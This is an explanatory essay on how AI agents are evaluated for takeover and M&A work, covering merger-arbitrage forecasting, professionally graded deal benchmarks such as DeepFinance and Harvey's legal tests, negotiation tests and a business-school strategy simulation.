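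These games also leave out coalitions. In the free-rider game, small shareholders decide separately, because the free-rider problem depends on their doing so. Real shareholders include large funds that know their votes may be decisive and can talk to one another, and a bidder may spend weeks assembling investors who will each pay only if the others do. The textbook result weakens when there are a few large holders, because a holder whose shares could decide the outcome may prefer selling at $110 to having the offer fail.

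The main limitation of these games is that most end after one decision. An agent can get every version of the acquiring-a-company game right without keeping a plan going, noticing that the plan has stopped working, or saving a concession for later. The games test one kind of reasoning that a bidder needs, but a contested takeover also requires these planning skills.

Even that piece may not transfer. Thaler reports an experiment in which construction managers who bid for contracts at work fell for the winner's curse as badly as students did. Their firms would soon have gone bankrupt if they had bid that way on real contracts. The researchers concluded that the managers relied on rules of thumb tied to familiar situations and had never learned the theory. An agent could have the opposite problem and know the theory perfectly without recognizing when to apply it in a real negotiation.

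## Forecasting how announced deals end

Takeover games have exact answers because they leave out most of what happens in a real contest. Real deals have no such answers, but an announced deal eventually closes or falls through, and an evaluator can then score earlier forecasts of the probability that it would close.

Some investors make these forecasts for a living. In merger arbitrage, a fund buys a target's shares after the announcement, usually for a little less than the offer, and earns the difference if the deal closes. If the deal collapses, the shares tend to fall back towards their old price, and the fund can lose far more than it stood to gain. Judging the odds can mean reading a hundred-page merger agreement, checking who owns the shares and how those owners have voted before, and predicting what regulators in several countries will do.

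The survey *Bridging Language Models and Financial Analysis* (2025) described attempts to predict merger outcomes with smaller models, including one that searched recorded conference calls for signs of risk, but called the use of large language models for this purpose unexplored. In *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models*, Jajal, Mucha and colleagues (2026) tested a system built on large language models against market prices on hundreds of real deals.

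### The probability implied by a share price

The formula for the value of a bid, used above for the Warner contest, also works backwards, from the target's current share price *S* to the chance *p* that investors give to the good outcome. *V* is again what shareholders receive if the deal closes and *F* the share price if it fails. Leaving out the termination fee, and assuming that investors price the share at its average payoff,

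*S* = *pV* + (1 − *p*)*F*, and so *p* = (*S* − *F*)/(*V* − *F*).

Suppose a share traded at $20 before the bid, the offer is $30 in cash and the share now trades at $28. The market-implied probability that the deal closes, *p*, is then (28 − 20)/(30 − 20), or 80%. A fund that buys at $28 gains $2 if the deal closes and loses $8 if it fails and the share returns to $20, so the fund breaks even if four out of five such deals close. Because *p* reflects the opinions of people with money at stake, it is a serious standard for any forecaster to beat.

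The estimate is also rough, partly because shareholders receive the $30 only when the deal closes. At 4% interest and a wait of 175 days, the median for American deals, $30 is worth $29.44 today and the implied probability rises to 85%. The value of *F* is a bigger problem, because nobody can observe what the shares would fetch if the deal failed. Jajal and colleagues used the average price over the 20 days before the announcement and adjusted it for later movements in the stock market. But if the company's own prospects had improved since then, so that its shares would fall only to $24, the same $28 price would imply a probability of 67%.

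The formula works worst in a bidding war. When investors expect a rival to offer more, a target's shares can trade above the current bid. At a share price of $31, the formula gives a probability of 110%, which the researchers cut to 100%.

### How the forecasting system works

Jajal and colleagues collected 1,648 deals for listed companies from 2022 to 2025. They left out deals under about $1 billion, purchases of minority stakes and sales of individual assets. They built the system on the 1,244 deals from before February 2025 and tested it on the 404 later deals, which spanned 42 countries.

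For each deal, the system gives probabilities for three outcomes: the deal closes as announced, it ends because a higher bid appears, as Netflix's agreement with Warner did, or it ends with no higher bid, which is the bad outcome for the target's shareholders. About 84% of the test deals closed and 3% gave way to a higher bid. That 3% is only about a dozen deals, so the test provides little evidence about bidding wars that a newcomer wins.

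Twelve research agents, running on GPT-4.1 or GPT-5, first prepare a file on the deal. One extracts basic terms, such as termination fees and voting thresholds. Others research topics such as the filings, the large shareholders, the regulatory risk, the financing and similar past mergers. Near the end, one agent checks the file for gaps and another lists coming events that could change the odds. Specialists in merger arbitrage spent months helping to refine the agents' instructions. The finished file is typically several thousand words long, and a forecasting model reads it and produces the probabilities. The system takes five forecasts and uses the median.

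The researchers built the forecasting model by fine-tuning a 2024 version of GPT-4o, which means training it further on examples. They used their knowledge of how each training deal had ended to write the examples. An agent first wrote a post-mortem of each deal. GPT-5.1 then wrote the report that a good analyst might have written at some earlier date. The report could cite only what was known on that date, but GPT-5.1 used the post-mortem to decide which facts deserved attention.

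The researchers softened the target probabilities too. Training a model to answer 0% or 100% tends to make it overconfident, so they mixed the real outcome with the market-implied probability from a week after the forecast date. The market-implied probability had a weight of 30% at the announcement, which fell to zero as the deal approached its end. For example, if a deal later collapsed and the market-implied probability of collapse was 20% a week after the announcement, the target at the announcement was 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 20%, or 76%.

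### Scoring the forecasts

A Brier score is the average squared error of probability forecasts, so lower is better. A forecaster who gives a deal an 80% chance of closing scores 0.04 (0.2 squared) if it closes and 0.64 (0.8 squared) if it fails.

A forecaster who knows nothing about individual deals can still get a good ordinary Brier score. When 84% of deals close, forecasting 84% every time scores about 0.134. Jajal and colleagues therefore used a class-balanced version, in which the good outcomes together count for half of the score and the bad outcomes for the other half. On this version, the constant forecast of 84% scores about 0.37. The best constant forecast is 50%, which scores 0.25, and a forecaster needs information about individual deals to do better.

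The researchers applied the score to two questions. The main one was whether the target's shareholders got a good outcome, which includes a higher bid. The other was whether the announced deal closed. A share price doesn't separate the chance that the deal closes from the chance of a higher bid, so market prices appear only in the first column.

| Forecaster | Good outcome for shareholders | Deal closed |
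|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Market prices | 0.229 | |
| Market prices, calibrated | 0.199 | |
| XGBoost | 0.186 | 0.164 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.259 | 0.239 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.250 | 0.227 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.231 | 0.210 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| GPT-4o | 0.201 | 0.177 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | 0.151 | 0.126 |

The calibrated market prices are the implied probabilities after a statistical correction fitted to earlier deals. XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees, used the market-implied probability and 26 facts about each deal, such as its size and whether the bid was hostile. The general models received the same files as the fine-tuned one.

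The fine-tuned system's score of 0.151 was 24% lower than that of calibrated market prices and 19% lower than XGBoost's. The general models scored 0.201 to 0.259, all worse than calibrated market prices, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse than always forecasting 50%. Only models whose training data ended before 31 January 2025 were eligible, because a newer model's training data might have included the outcomes of the test deals. Models from late 2026 may do much better or worse, but we can't tell which from this experiment.

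Oddly, GPT-4o, the oldest of the general models, scored best among them on the main question. The two parts of the Brier score suggest a reason. One measures calibration, which is good when about 80% of the deals given an 80% chance turn out well. The other measures discrimination, the ability to separate risky deals from safe ones. On discrimination, the general models scored between 0.101 and 0.111 (lower is better), and fine-tuning left GPT-4o's figure almost unchanged at 0.112. Market prices scored 0.183. By this measure, which the researchers call coarse, even the unmodified models separated risky deals from safe ones better than market prices did. They did badly overall because their probabilities were poorly calibrated, and fine-tuning cut GPT-4o's calibration error from 0.089 to 0.039.

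Some of that error comes from the class-balanced score, which, unlike the ordinary one, doesn't reward honest probabilities. If 84% of deals turn out well, a forecaster who correctly believes that a deal has a 95% chance gets the best expected score by answering 78%. The prompt told every model to start from historical completion rates, which is sensible advice for an investor but worsens scores under this rule. The fine-tuned model, by contrast, trained on a set in which failed deals were overrepresented, which would have made its forecasts more pessimistic. When the researchers removed that adjustment, its score worsened to 0.170, still better than XGBoost's 0.186, so the adjustment explains only part of the lead.

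The balanced score also gives half its weight to the bad outcomes, and the test set had only about 58 of them, so a few unusual failures could noticeably change the results. Still, the system's lead over every other method was statistically significant.

### Where the accuracy came from

The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.151 |
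| Half the training deals | 0.177 |
| No hindsight in the training reports | 0.183 |
| No market prices in the training targets | 0.181 |
| Basic deal terms only | 0.172 |
| Basic deal terms and shareholder ownership | 0.158 |

Hindsight made the largest difference. Doubling the training set from half to full size also helped considerably, so more deals would probably improve the system further. The last two rows are the most relevant to takeovers. When the model had only the basic terms, adding information about who owned the shares helped more than any other single addition the researchers tried. Adding only information about similar past mergers didn't help at all (0.175).

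The researchers also edited the file on one deal by hand to see how the forecast changed. The system originally gave the deal an 82% chance of closing. Adding opposition from a major shareholder lowered the forecast to 54%. A recommendation against the deal from ISS, a firm that advises funds on how to vote, lowered it to 73%. A 10% increase in the offer raised it to 91%, and rumours of financing trouble lowered it only to 81%. Each change was in the expected direction, but there is no way to check the sizes, because these events never happened to that deal. One might well expect financing rumours to lower the forecast by more than one point, given how much Warner's board worried about Paramount's financing.

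GPT-5 sorted the system's 100 largest errors by cause and attributed 60 to missing, outdated or incorrect facts in the file. In another 20 cases the system had the key fact but gave it too little weight, and in 17 it identified the right risks but chose the wrong probability. Several of the missing facts are essential to a bidder in a hostile takeover. The system gave an 81% chance of completion to a deal that a shareholder with a stake of more than 30% could block, and 75% to one that the target's board had already publicly rejected. It gave 98% to a tender offer without knowing that the offer needed acceptances from two-thirds of the shares.

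### Leakage, and who ran the test

Forecasts of past deals are a fair test only if the forecaster has no access to the outcome. The limit on training data addresses outcomes a model might have learned in training. To prevent lookups, the researchers kept the forecasting agents off the open web and away from news feeds, because publishers edit old pages and search engines insert current information into old results. The agents could read only filings, company statements and other reliably dated documents from before the forecast date. This restriction probably caused many of the missing facts. Anyone replaying a past takeover as a test would face the same trade-off between hiding the outcome and giving agents complete information, but forecasts of future events, such as the fate of new ventures, avoid it.

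The researchers also selected deals by fixed rules, so they couldn't favour those with memorable endings. Some of the documents mentioned share prices, from which the model could have copied the market's opinion. It apparently didn't do this much, since its forecasts had a correlation of only 0.36 with market-implied probabilities, compared with 0.75 for XGBoost's. Hindsight is harder to rule out in the agents' instructions, which the specialists refined by reviewing past deals they had covered themselves. If any of those deals came from the test period, the specialists' knowledge of how they ended may have shaped the system.

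Jajal and colleagues all work for Balyasny Asset Management, an investment firm that trades on forecasts like these. The firm uses OpenAI's models, and a customer story on OpenAI's website, *How Balyasny Asset Management built an AI research engine* (2026), names one of the group, Charlie Flanagan, as the firm's chief AI officer and describes a "Merger Arbitrage Superforecaster" agent already in use there. Both companies benefit if the system looks good, but Balyasny also has a reason to want accurate figures, since it would lose money by trusting a bad forecaster. Outsiders would find it hard to repeat the test because the system depends on commercial data and the firm's own document store. The paper reports forecasting scores but not trading profits.

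### Choosing which deals to make

Merger arbitrageurs start from a deal that a company's managers have already decided to make. Two studies have examined whether AI could help managers with that decision. Both judged deals by the acquirer's abnormal return, which is the part of the change in its share price around the announcement that wider market movements don't explain.

Qu, Kumar and Tong (2026), in *The Role of Predictions in Acquisition Decision Making*, applied conventional machine learning to 13,237 acquisitions that listed American companies completed between 1976 and 2022. They described each deal with 286 variables, such as its relative size and the acquirer's record. They trained several models on the earlier 10,590 deals and used the best, a random forest, to predict the three-day abnormal return in the remaining 2,647. The random forest explained 4.1% of the variation in those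 returns. Qu and colleagues point out that this is in line with other work on predicting market returns, where small advantages can be valuable.

The model correctly predicted the direction of the return in 57.8% of deals. The reported baselines are 50%, the accuracy expected from coin flips, and 51.8%, the share of positive returns in the training deals. But returns in the test period were positive 57.6% of the time, so someone who always predicted a gain would have been right in only five fewer deals out of 2,647. The predictions still contained some information. Returns were positive in 60% of the deals for which the model predicted a gain and in 50% of the others. Acquirers' shareholders gained an average of $41 million per deal in the first group and lost an average of $20 million per deal in the second. Acquirers as a whole would have avoided about $13.5 billion in losses by skipping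 every deal with a negative prediction.

That last figure assumes that skipping a deal would not have moved the share price and that the managers would have done nothing else with the money. To compare real deals with alternatives, Qu and colleagues paired each acquirer with five other targets, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the real one, and used the model to predict the market's reaction. Its average prediction was 0.66% for the real deals, 0.56% for the random pairs and 0.59% for the similar ones. Qu and colleagues take this as a sign that managers choose better than chance. However, no investor reacted to the invented deals, so the only evidence about them is the model's prediction. The invented deals also used typical terms, whereas managers had chosen the terms of the real ones.

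Mirzayev, Testoni and Vanneste (2025), in *Artificial Agents and the evaluation of M&As*, removed the names from the announcements of 109 deals between listed American companies and asked language models to evaluate the deals in four ways. In one set-up the model answered without reasoning step by step, in another it followed steps the researchers had laid out, in a third it chose its own steps, and in the fourth several agents worked together. Only the group of agents usefully separated good deals from bad ones. The half of the deals it ranked highest had abnormal returns totalling $571 million, and the other half lost $1,273 million.

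This is encouraging for teams of agents, but Mirzayev and colleagues had only about 55 deals in each half, and a few very large acquirers can dominate a total in dollars. A model may also recognize a famous merger by its details even with the names removed. In both studies, the "value" of a deal is investors' judgment of it in the first few days, which is available at once but may be wrong.

### What another move would have brought

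Even a perfect forecaster of deals might be a poor bidder. In February 2026, an investor forecasting whether Netflix's agreement with Warner would close had to estimate how likely Paramount was to make a better offer, while Paramount had to decide what to offer, when, and with whose guarantee. The investor could have confidently forecast a higher bid without knowing how to construct one. A forecaster also doesn't have to handle the consequences of its earlier choices. The fine-tuned system made 1,115 forecasts across the 404 test deals, about three for each, and none of them affected the deal or what the system faced next.

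A planner needs a different kind of probability, the chance of success *if* it makes a certain move. Past deals are a poor source for this because each shows the result of only one course of action, which the bidder had reasons for choosing. Suppose that 90% of deals close when shareholders don't object. When they do object, 50% close if the bidder holds its price and 70% close if it raises its offer. Suppose also that bidders always raise their offers when shareholders object and never otherwise. In the records, 70% of deals with a raised offer will have closed, against 90% of the rest. A forecaster that learned these rates would be perfectly calibrated on future deals, as long as bidders kept behaving the same way. But a bidder that relied on it for advice would conclude that raising an offer lowers the chance of success by 20 percentage points, when it actually increases the chance by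 20 points if shareholders object.

More detailed records wouldn't solve this. An analyst who knew which deals had met opposition could see that 70% of those closed, but couldn't learn the 50% figure, because no bidder in these records met opposition and held its price. Real bidders vary more in how they respond, so with enough deals and careful statistics a researcher can sometimes find comparable cases in which bidders acted differently. But large contested takeovers are rare, and they differ in so many ways that close comparisons are hard to find.

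For the same reason, a good forecasting score doesn't show that a model can simulate the shareholders in a takeover. Such a simulation would need estimates like the fine-tuned system's, that a 10% higher offer would add nine percentage points to a deal's chances, but the system's score of 0.151 doesn't show whether that estimate is right. If the simulated shareholders instead followed the forecaster in the example above, an agent practising against them would learn never to raise its bid.

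## Deal work graded by professionals

Bankers and lawyers who work on a deal produce documents such as valuations, risk memos and marked-up contracts. Much of this work starts in a data room, the set of confidential records that a target opens to a possible buyer. In 2026 several groups published tests in which an agent receives such records and has to produce the work an analyst or junior lawyer would hand to their boss. Experienced professionals write a rubric, or list of separate criteria, for each task, and graders mark the agent's work against it.

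### DeepFinance

*DeepFinance* (Hahn, Shibata and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 21 tasks from investment banking and private equity (the business of buying companies with investors' money). Each task takes a professional 27.1 hours on average. The agent gets a request of about 240 words and a data room of about 19 files, made from real records with the identifying details removed. The files include spreadsheets, contracts, emails and chat logs, and some of them contradict each other.

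Professionals from firms such as J.P. Morgan, UBS and Evercore wrote the rubrics, which average 84 criteria each. The criteria cover output, such as whether a figure is right; workflow, such as whether the agent found and used the relevant record; and judgment, such as whether the evidence supports an assumption.

Hahn and colleagues tested 22 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, and ran each one ten times on every task. They ran each model in the harness its customers are most likely to use, such as Claude Code for Anthropic's models. They left web search on and switched off only the tool for asking the user a question. The table shows the top eight configurations and the lowest-ranked one.

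| Model | Maker | Criteria met | 95% interval | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57.6% | 49.5–66.2 | $6.73 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 54.8% | 46.2–64.4 | $8.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 54.6% | 46.0–63.9 | $6.94 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 54.3% | 46.9–62.2 | $1.17 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | OpenAI | 47.2% | 40.2–54.8 | $0.69 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 45.6% | 40.7–51.3 | $12.02 |
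| Muse Wonder 1.0 | Meta | 44.2% | 38.8–50.3 | $9.41 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 41.4% | 34.6–48.8 | $2.84 |
| Inkling Small | Thinking Machines | 10.9% | 7.3–14.8 | $0.15 |

The top four are statistically indistinguishable. Ten attempts per task average out variation between runs, but the intervals are still wide because there are only 21 tasks and scores evidently vary a lot between them. Halving the intervals would take roughly four times as many tasks.

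### The Corliss task

In the one task that Hahn and colleagues describe in detail, Pinecrest wants to acquire a company called Corliss. The agent's boss writes in a hurry because the investment committee meets that afternoon. Declan, on the sellers' side, still wants $50.50 million at completion and another $3 million later if both "Quarrie parts" go into production. The boss wants to know what Pinecrest would have to pay at completion, what Declan's terms would cost in total, and what price to recommend. The boss adds that signing will probably happen at the end of January.

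The agent has to reconcile the 18 files in the data room. It rebuilds the year's revenue line by line from a ledger and registers, taking into account emails about an invoice and warranty costs. One of the two peer companies ends its financial year in March, so the agent has to adjust that company's earnings to the calendar year. Someone called Owen has put forward a figure of 56, which the agent shouldn't accept as the most that Pinecrest can pay.

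That ceiling comes from the reference solution's valuation of Corliss. The solution puts sustainable earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization at $7.52 million and multiplies them by 8.735, the median ratio for the peers, to get about $65.7 million. Subtracting debt and a working capital adjustment leaves $53.877 million for the shares.

The sustainable earnings include nothing for Quarrie, because Pinecrest's rules count such earnings only if they are at least 80% likely. Both parts need the same approval, which has a 95% chance, and each must then pass its own field trial, which has a 90% chance. The chance that both reach production is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 76.95%. Either part alone has an 85.5% chance, so an agent that considered them separately could easily have counted both.

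The price Pinecrest should offer depends on how the sellers divide the money. Shareholders known as the Hale group must receive $18.5 million in cash at completion, and different classes of share have different claims on the proceeds. To meet that requirement, Pinecrest would ordinarily have to pay $52.058 million. But the sale documents let the buyer choose the completion date, and $50.803 million is enough if the deal completes on 1 April 2026, after the third anniversary of an earlier share issue.

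The reference solution therefore recommends offering $50.803 million in cash, with no Quarrie payment and completion on 1 April. Declan's structure would have a higher expected cost, $52.911 million. His $50.50 million is slightly too low to give the Hale group its $18.5 million, so Pinecrest would have to pay $50.603 million at completion, and it would have a 76.95% chance of paying another $3 million.

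Hahn and colleagues also report on an acquisition task in which moving the closing date lowered the required offer by $1.25 million. Every attempt by a frontier model missed this saving, although several identified that the buyer could choose the date. The paper doesn't name the task, but it may well be the Corliss one, since the two Corliss prices differ by $1.255 million. The agents had the relevant fact and could do the arithmetic, but never calculated how a different date would change the price. A bidder in a long contest has to look for opportunities like this constantly.

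Other failures were similar. In a lending task, agents used the right method to calculate how much a company could borrow but started from the wrong earnings figure. In a task about drug royalties, they correctly applied complicated payment rules to a forecast that left out a sales channel.

### Grading the answer or the path

Some evaluators score only the final output. Halluminate's diligence benchmark has 88 problems drawn from anonymized private deals, according to AI Engineer's *Halluminate*. Halluminate also examines the agents' steps, but Hahn and colleagues point out that its score is based entirely on checks of the final output.

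This leaves an agent free to work in any sound way, and graders are unlikely to disagree about whether a number is right. But an agent can also reach the right number for bad reasons. If it used Corliss's unadjusted earnings of $7.18 million instead of the sustainable $7.52 million, it would value the shares at about $50.9 million, $3 million too low. It could still recommend $50.803 million, because that price depends on the Hale group's cash and the valuation only sets a ceiling. A grader who looked only at the price would see nothing wrong. If the agent's earnings figure had been another $15,000 lower, the ceiling would have fallen below the price and the agent would have advised against a good deal.

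The same mistake shows how one early error can make an agent fail many criteria. The agent would get the earnings wrong, and therefore also the value of the business, the value of the shares and the most that Pinecrest may pay. Hahn and colleagues warn against treating the number of failed criteria as the number of separate mistakes. A score of 55% might reflect three bad decisions or forty. Their score also weights all 136 of the task's criteria equally, so the price recommended to the committee counts no more than any other criterion.

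*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks that take bankers about five hours each. Its rubrics average 150 criteria, each weighted from 1 to 10. In one task, an agent had to model a purchase of PagerDuty by Datadog, both software companies. It did all the calculations in a program and pasted only the results into the spreadsheet, so changing the purchase price would not have updated anything else. The agent scored 22 out of 100. Paramount raised its price six times in the fight for Warner, and bankers could not have used a model like this after the first increase.

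Grading how an agent reaches its result is difficult. The three workflow criteria that Hahn and colleagues published for Corliss all concern what the finished workbook shows, such as a line-by-line reconciliation of revenue. Graders also see the agent's steps, but criteria like these partly measure how thoroughly the agent documents its work. That is reasonable in banking, where a boss has to be able to trace every number, but it is quite different from measuring how well the agent plans.

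### How far the graders agree

Two bankers who graded the same work against the same BankerToolBench rubric agreed 84.6% of the time. The automated grader, an AI agent that opens the files and checks the formulas, agreed with the bankers 88.2% of the time, so it was about as reliable as a second banker on individual criteria.

Bankers agreed much less about overall quality. When one rated a piece of work highly, a second gave the same rating less than half the time. Many bankers who compared two pieces side by side later admitted they had forgotten to check whether the key values came from formulas. A rubric prevents this kind of oversight, but it can also make graders consistent about things that hardly matter. For example, an agent lost marks for making a slide deck in Netflix's red instead of the standard blue. Committees of bankers wrote such different rubrics for similar tasks that Lau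 and colleagues gave them AI-drafted criteria and templates to start from.

*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) found automated grading less reliable. The correlation between its AI judge's scores and the experts' was only 0.20 without a detailed rubric and 0.62 with one. Even with the rubric, the judge scored the agents' work too high.

Finance professionals also did ten of the tasks, which took them an average of 18.3 hours each. Other experts graded the results. The professionals scored 77.2%, GPT-5.4 scored 70.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 61.8%. Two of the ten tasks were models of real mergers. The professional beat both agents on Cisco's purchase of Splunk, but both agents beat the professional on Johnson & Johnson's purchase of Shockwave.

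Hahn and colleagues report no human score, so it's unclear how far GPT-6 Astra's 57.6% is from a good analyst's score. They also don't say how often their graders agree with experts. Each of the 22 configurations ran each of the 21 tasks ten times, so the graders had to make nearly 390,000 separate decisions.

The choice of harness adds a smaller uncertainty. When Lau and colleagues ran the same models in three harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6's score varied by 0.3 points and GPT-5.2's by 2.2. Differences of this size are too small to explain most of the gaps on DeepFinance, but only 3.3 points separate its top four.

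Percentages like these don't measure whether anyone could use the work. The best model on BankerToolBench, GPT-5.4, failed nearly half of the criteria. Bankers judged none of the work they reviewed ready to send, but more than half of them would have used it as a starting point, according to The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready*. OpenAI has since released much stronger models.

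### All-or-nothing grading in legal work

Lawyers check a target's contracts, disputes and permits before a purchase. Older legal datasets, such as MAUD, test whether a model understands a single merger agreement. *From Data Room to Report* (Hübers, Uedelhoven and colleagues, 2026) describes work with a German law firm on a system that handles the whole data room. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 ranked the correct document type first, out of 72, for 98% of the documents in one real data room and 95% in another. The lawyers kept the legal assessments and risk ratings for themselves, so the trial didn't test those.

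*Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a test from Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms. It has 1,250 tasks and more than 75,000 grading criteria, or about 60 per task. In one task, a law firm partner wants a memo on the fictional $458 million purchase of Crestview Software Solutions. The agent has to find the contracts that a change of ownership would affect, rate each risk and recommend what to do. The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine planted problems, and an agent that misses one criterion fails the task. Grupen and colleagues argue that a memo with eight of ten risks isn't 80% useful, because either missing risk could change the price or surface after the deal closes.

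Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) gives results for 120 unpublished tasks as of 19 November 2026. The leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.3% of the criteria but completed only 27.1% of the tasks. If each task had 60 criteria and the model met each one independently with that probability, it would complete about 10% of the tasks. The higher actual completion rate suggests that misses cluster in the same tasks, which would happen if a single error failed several criteria.

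The ranking is very different from DeepFinance's. Gemini 4 Argon came first here but eighth on DeepFinance, while GPT-6 Astra completed 7.1% of the legal tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 9.2%. The judges were an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model, so bias towards their own makers can't explain the difference. The grading rule may explain part of it. GPT-6.2 Astra met 94.6% of the criteria, only 1.7 percentage points below Gemini 4 Argon, but completed 16.3% of the tasks, nearly 11 points below. A ranking this sensitive to a few missed criteria is weak evidence about which agent would handle a deal better.

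All-or-nothing grading also magnifies the grader's mistakes. A grader that wrongly fails 1% of the criteria an agent has met would reject a perfect memo with 60 criteria 45% of the time. Harvey recently removed 17 criteria from the unpublished set because no agent could have met them. Any one of these criteria was enough to make its task impossible to pass.

Harvey has also designed a much larger test, described in *Extending Legal Agent Bench to M&A Due Diligence* (Pereyra, 2026). The fictional target, Sentinel Cloud Security, has a data room of more than 3,500 documents, far more text than an agent can process at once. Some of the planted problems are in a single contract, and others can be found only by reading several memos together. Others are missing documents, such as proof that the company owns or leases its offices. Because Harvey planted the problems, its graders can check an agent's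 work against a list of them, which doesn't exist for a real deal. Pereyra expects current agents to struggle because they have learned to search efficiently, whereas diligence requires reading everything. Harvey published the design without any scores.

### Who makes the tests

Nearly all of these tests come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Handshake AI, which made BankerToolBench, places experts inside AI companies to help train their models. Halluminate sells training environments to AI companies. Harvey trains its own legal model and advertises its scores on legal benchmarks. Julius, which made DeepFinance, sells an AI tool for analysing data.

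A seller of training material benefits when models do badly on its test and visibly improve with training. Lau and colleagues raised a small model's score from 1% to 13% by training it on 80 of their tasks, although they ask others not to train on the benchmark. This incentive doesn't make their figures wrong, and they released the tasks and the grader so that outsiders can check the results.

DeepFinance is harder to check, because Hahn and colleagues published only one sample task, with nine of its 136 criteria. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on evaluators that hide all or part of their tests. But secrecy also keeps the answers out of training data and out of reach of agents with web search.

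### Negotiating without an opponent

The agent's work in the Corliss task ends when it recommends an offer. By the odds given in the task, Declan's demand is worth about $52.8 million to the sellers, so he would give up about $2 million by accepting $50.803 million. He might refuse, insist on an earlier date or look for another buyer, and a real bidder would need a plan for each of these responses.

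A data room also requires a cooperative seller, because the target's board decides who gets access. A hostile bidder may have to rely on public filings. Even in a friendly deal, the first reading leads to further requests and interviews, as Pereyra notes. On DeepFinance, the agent has everything it needs from the start and can't ask anyone questions.

Tests of contract negotiation come closer to a contest. *Extending Harvey's Legal Agent Bench to In-House Contracting* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) added 500 tasks. In one, an agent might have to answer the other side's changes to a contract, working out what the parties have already settled, what to concede and what to refer to a human because it lacks the authority. Each task covers a single step, and Harvey has left it to future work to add a negotiating partner that reacts to the agent.

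RedlineBench, which the training-data company micro1 built with the law firm Crosby, follows software contracts through four turns of negotiation. Lawyers played both sides and wrote criteria for each turn. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 50.5%. All four models did worst on the opening turn, scoring from 18% to 30%, although the lawyers agreed most about what mattered on that turn. In later turns the models mostly scored between 50% and 60%, but the lawyers agreed less, which makes those scores harder to interpret. A test based on a long takeover contest would have the same problem.

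The models also accepted too many of the other side's changes. They met 80% to 99% of the criteria that called for accepting a change, but only 6% to 50% of those that called for rejecting one. This is surprising because models in Liang and Xu's experiment haggled for too long over price and quantity. Perhaps the harm from a lower price is easier for a model to detect than the harm from a changed clause.

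RedlineBench can't show the consequences of this agreeableness, because the lawyers wrote the other side's moves in advance. A model that gives up an important protection in the second turn doesn't have to negotiate without it in the fourth. It receives the lawyers' version of the contract, which doesn't include its concession.

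## Running a simulated company alone

Each decision an agent makes in a simulated company changes the company it has to run afterward, so it must deal with the consequences of its own mistakes. This is not the case in RedlineBench, where the negotiations are scripted.

These simulations all work in roughly the same way. A program keeps a full record of a company and its market, including things no manager could know, such as the highest price each customer would pay. The agent sees only part of this record, usually as accounts and sales reports. It makes its decisions for the week, month or year, and the program applies its rules to produce the next reports. Most simulations also add random variation. Many effects are delayed; for example, cutting research saves money at once, but any loss of customers may come years later. At the end, the program usually calculates a score from the company's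 results, so no expert has to grade them. An evaluator can also repeat a run with the same seed, the number that fixes the simulation's random events.

### Back Bay Battery

Business schools use simulations like these to teach strategy. Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, gave one of them, Back Bay Battery, to 34 language models.

The player manages a battery maker for eight years. An established battery brings in about 80% of revenue, and a new technology, the supercapacitor, brings in the rest. Each year the player forecasts sales, sets prices and divides a small research budget among possible improvements to both products. A language model did this by returning 14 numbers and an explanation.

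Around the fourth year, foreign competition cuts into sales of the old batteries, and even good management can only limit the decline. Supercapacitor sales can grow very quickly, but only after several years of steady research on the features customers want. Ignoring supercapacitors leaves the player with a profitable company in decline, while spending too much on them too early uses up the profits that fund the research. The player is fired, which ends the run, after three annual losses in a row or if sales fall too far short of forecasts.

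When Allen and McDonald asked six models how to win Back Bay Battery, four gave detailed answers that matched public teaching materials. The researchers therefore rewrote the briefing and changed every name before the models saw it. The company became EnergyCo, and supercapacitors became "quantum storage cells". When they asked about EnergyCo, none of the six models could give useful advice. A model could still recognize the general situation of a firm with a profitable old technology and a promising new one, and Allen and McDonald wanted it to use that kind of knowledge.

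The instructions set no goal, such as maximizing profit. Allen and McDonald scored each run on total profit, total revenue, and the new technology's revenue in the final year, which they left out of total revenue to avoid counting it twice. They placed each result *x* on a scale from 0 for the worst run in the data to 1 for the best, and averaged the three:

score = ⅓ × the sum of (*x* − worst)/(best − worst) over the three measures.

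A run with the highest profit but the lowest figures on both other measures would score only 0.33. The score also has no meaning outside this set of runs, because adding a new best or worst run would change every run's score.

Allen and McDonald compared the models with 249 MBA students at a leading American university, using the students' first attempts between 2018 and 2025. They ran most of the commercial models in August 2025 and the newest in December. Early models such as GPT-3.5 did much worse than the students. OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, scored highest, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and all four beat the students' average. Scores then fell, and GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 all did worse than the average student.

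The later models tended to make good profits from the old batteries and invest little in the new ones. GPT-5 explained one decision by writing "Pause all QSC R&D due to long lead times" (QSC was the disguised name for supercapacitors), even though research with long lead times has to start early.

It isn't clear that models got worse at strategy over time. The versions of o3 and o4-mini in the test both date from 16 April 2025, yet the smaller o4-mini came second while o3 fell below the students. When Allen and McDonald told the models to focus on the emerging technology, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved slightly, but models like o3-mini overspent on supercapacitors and lost their jobs early. With that instruction, newer models tended to do better than older ones, although the average score was much lower than without it.

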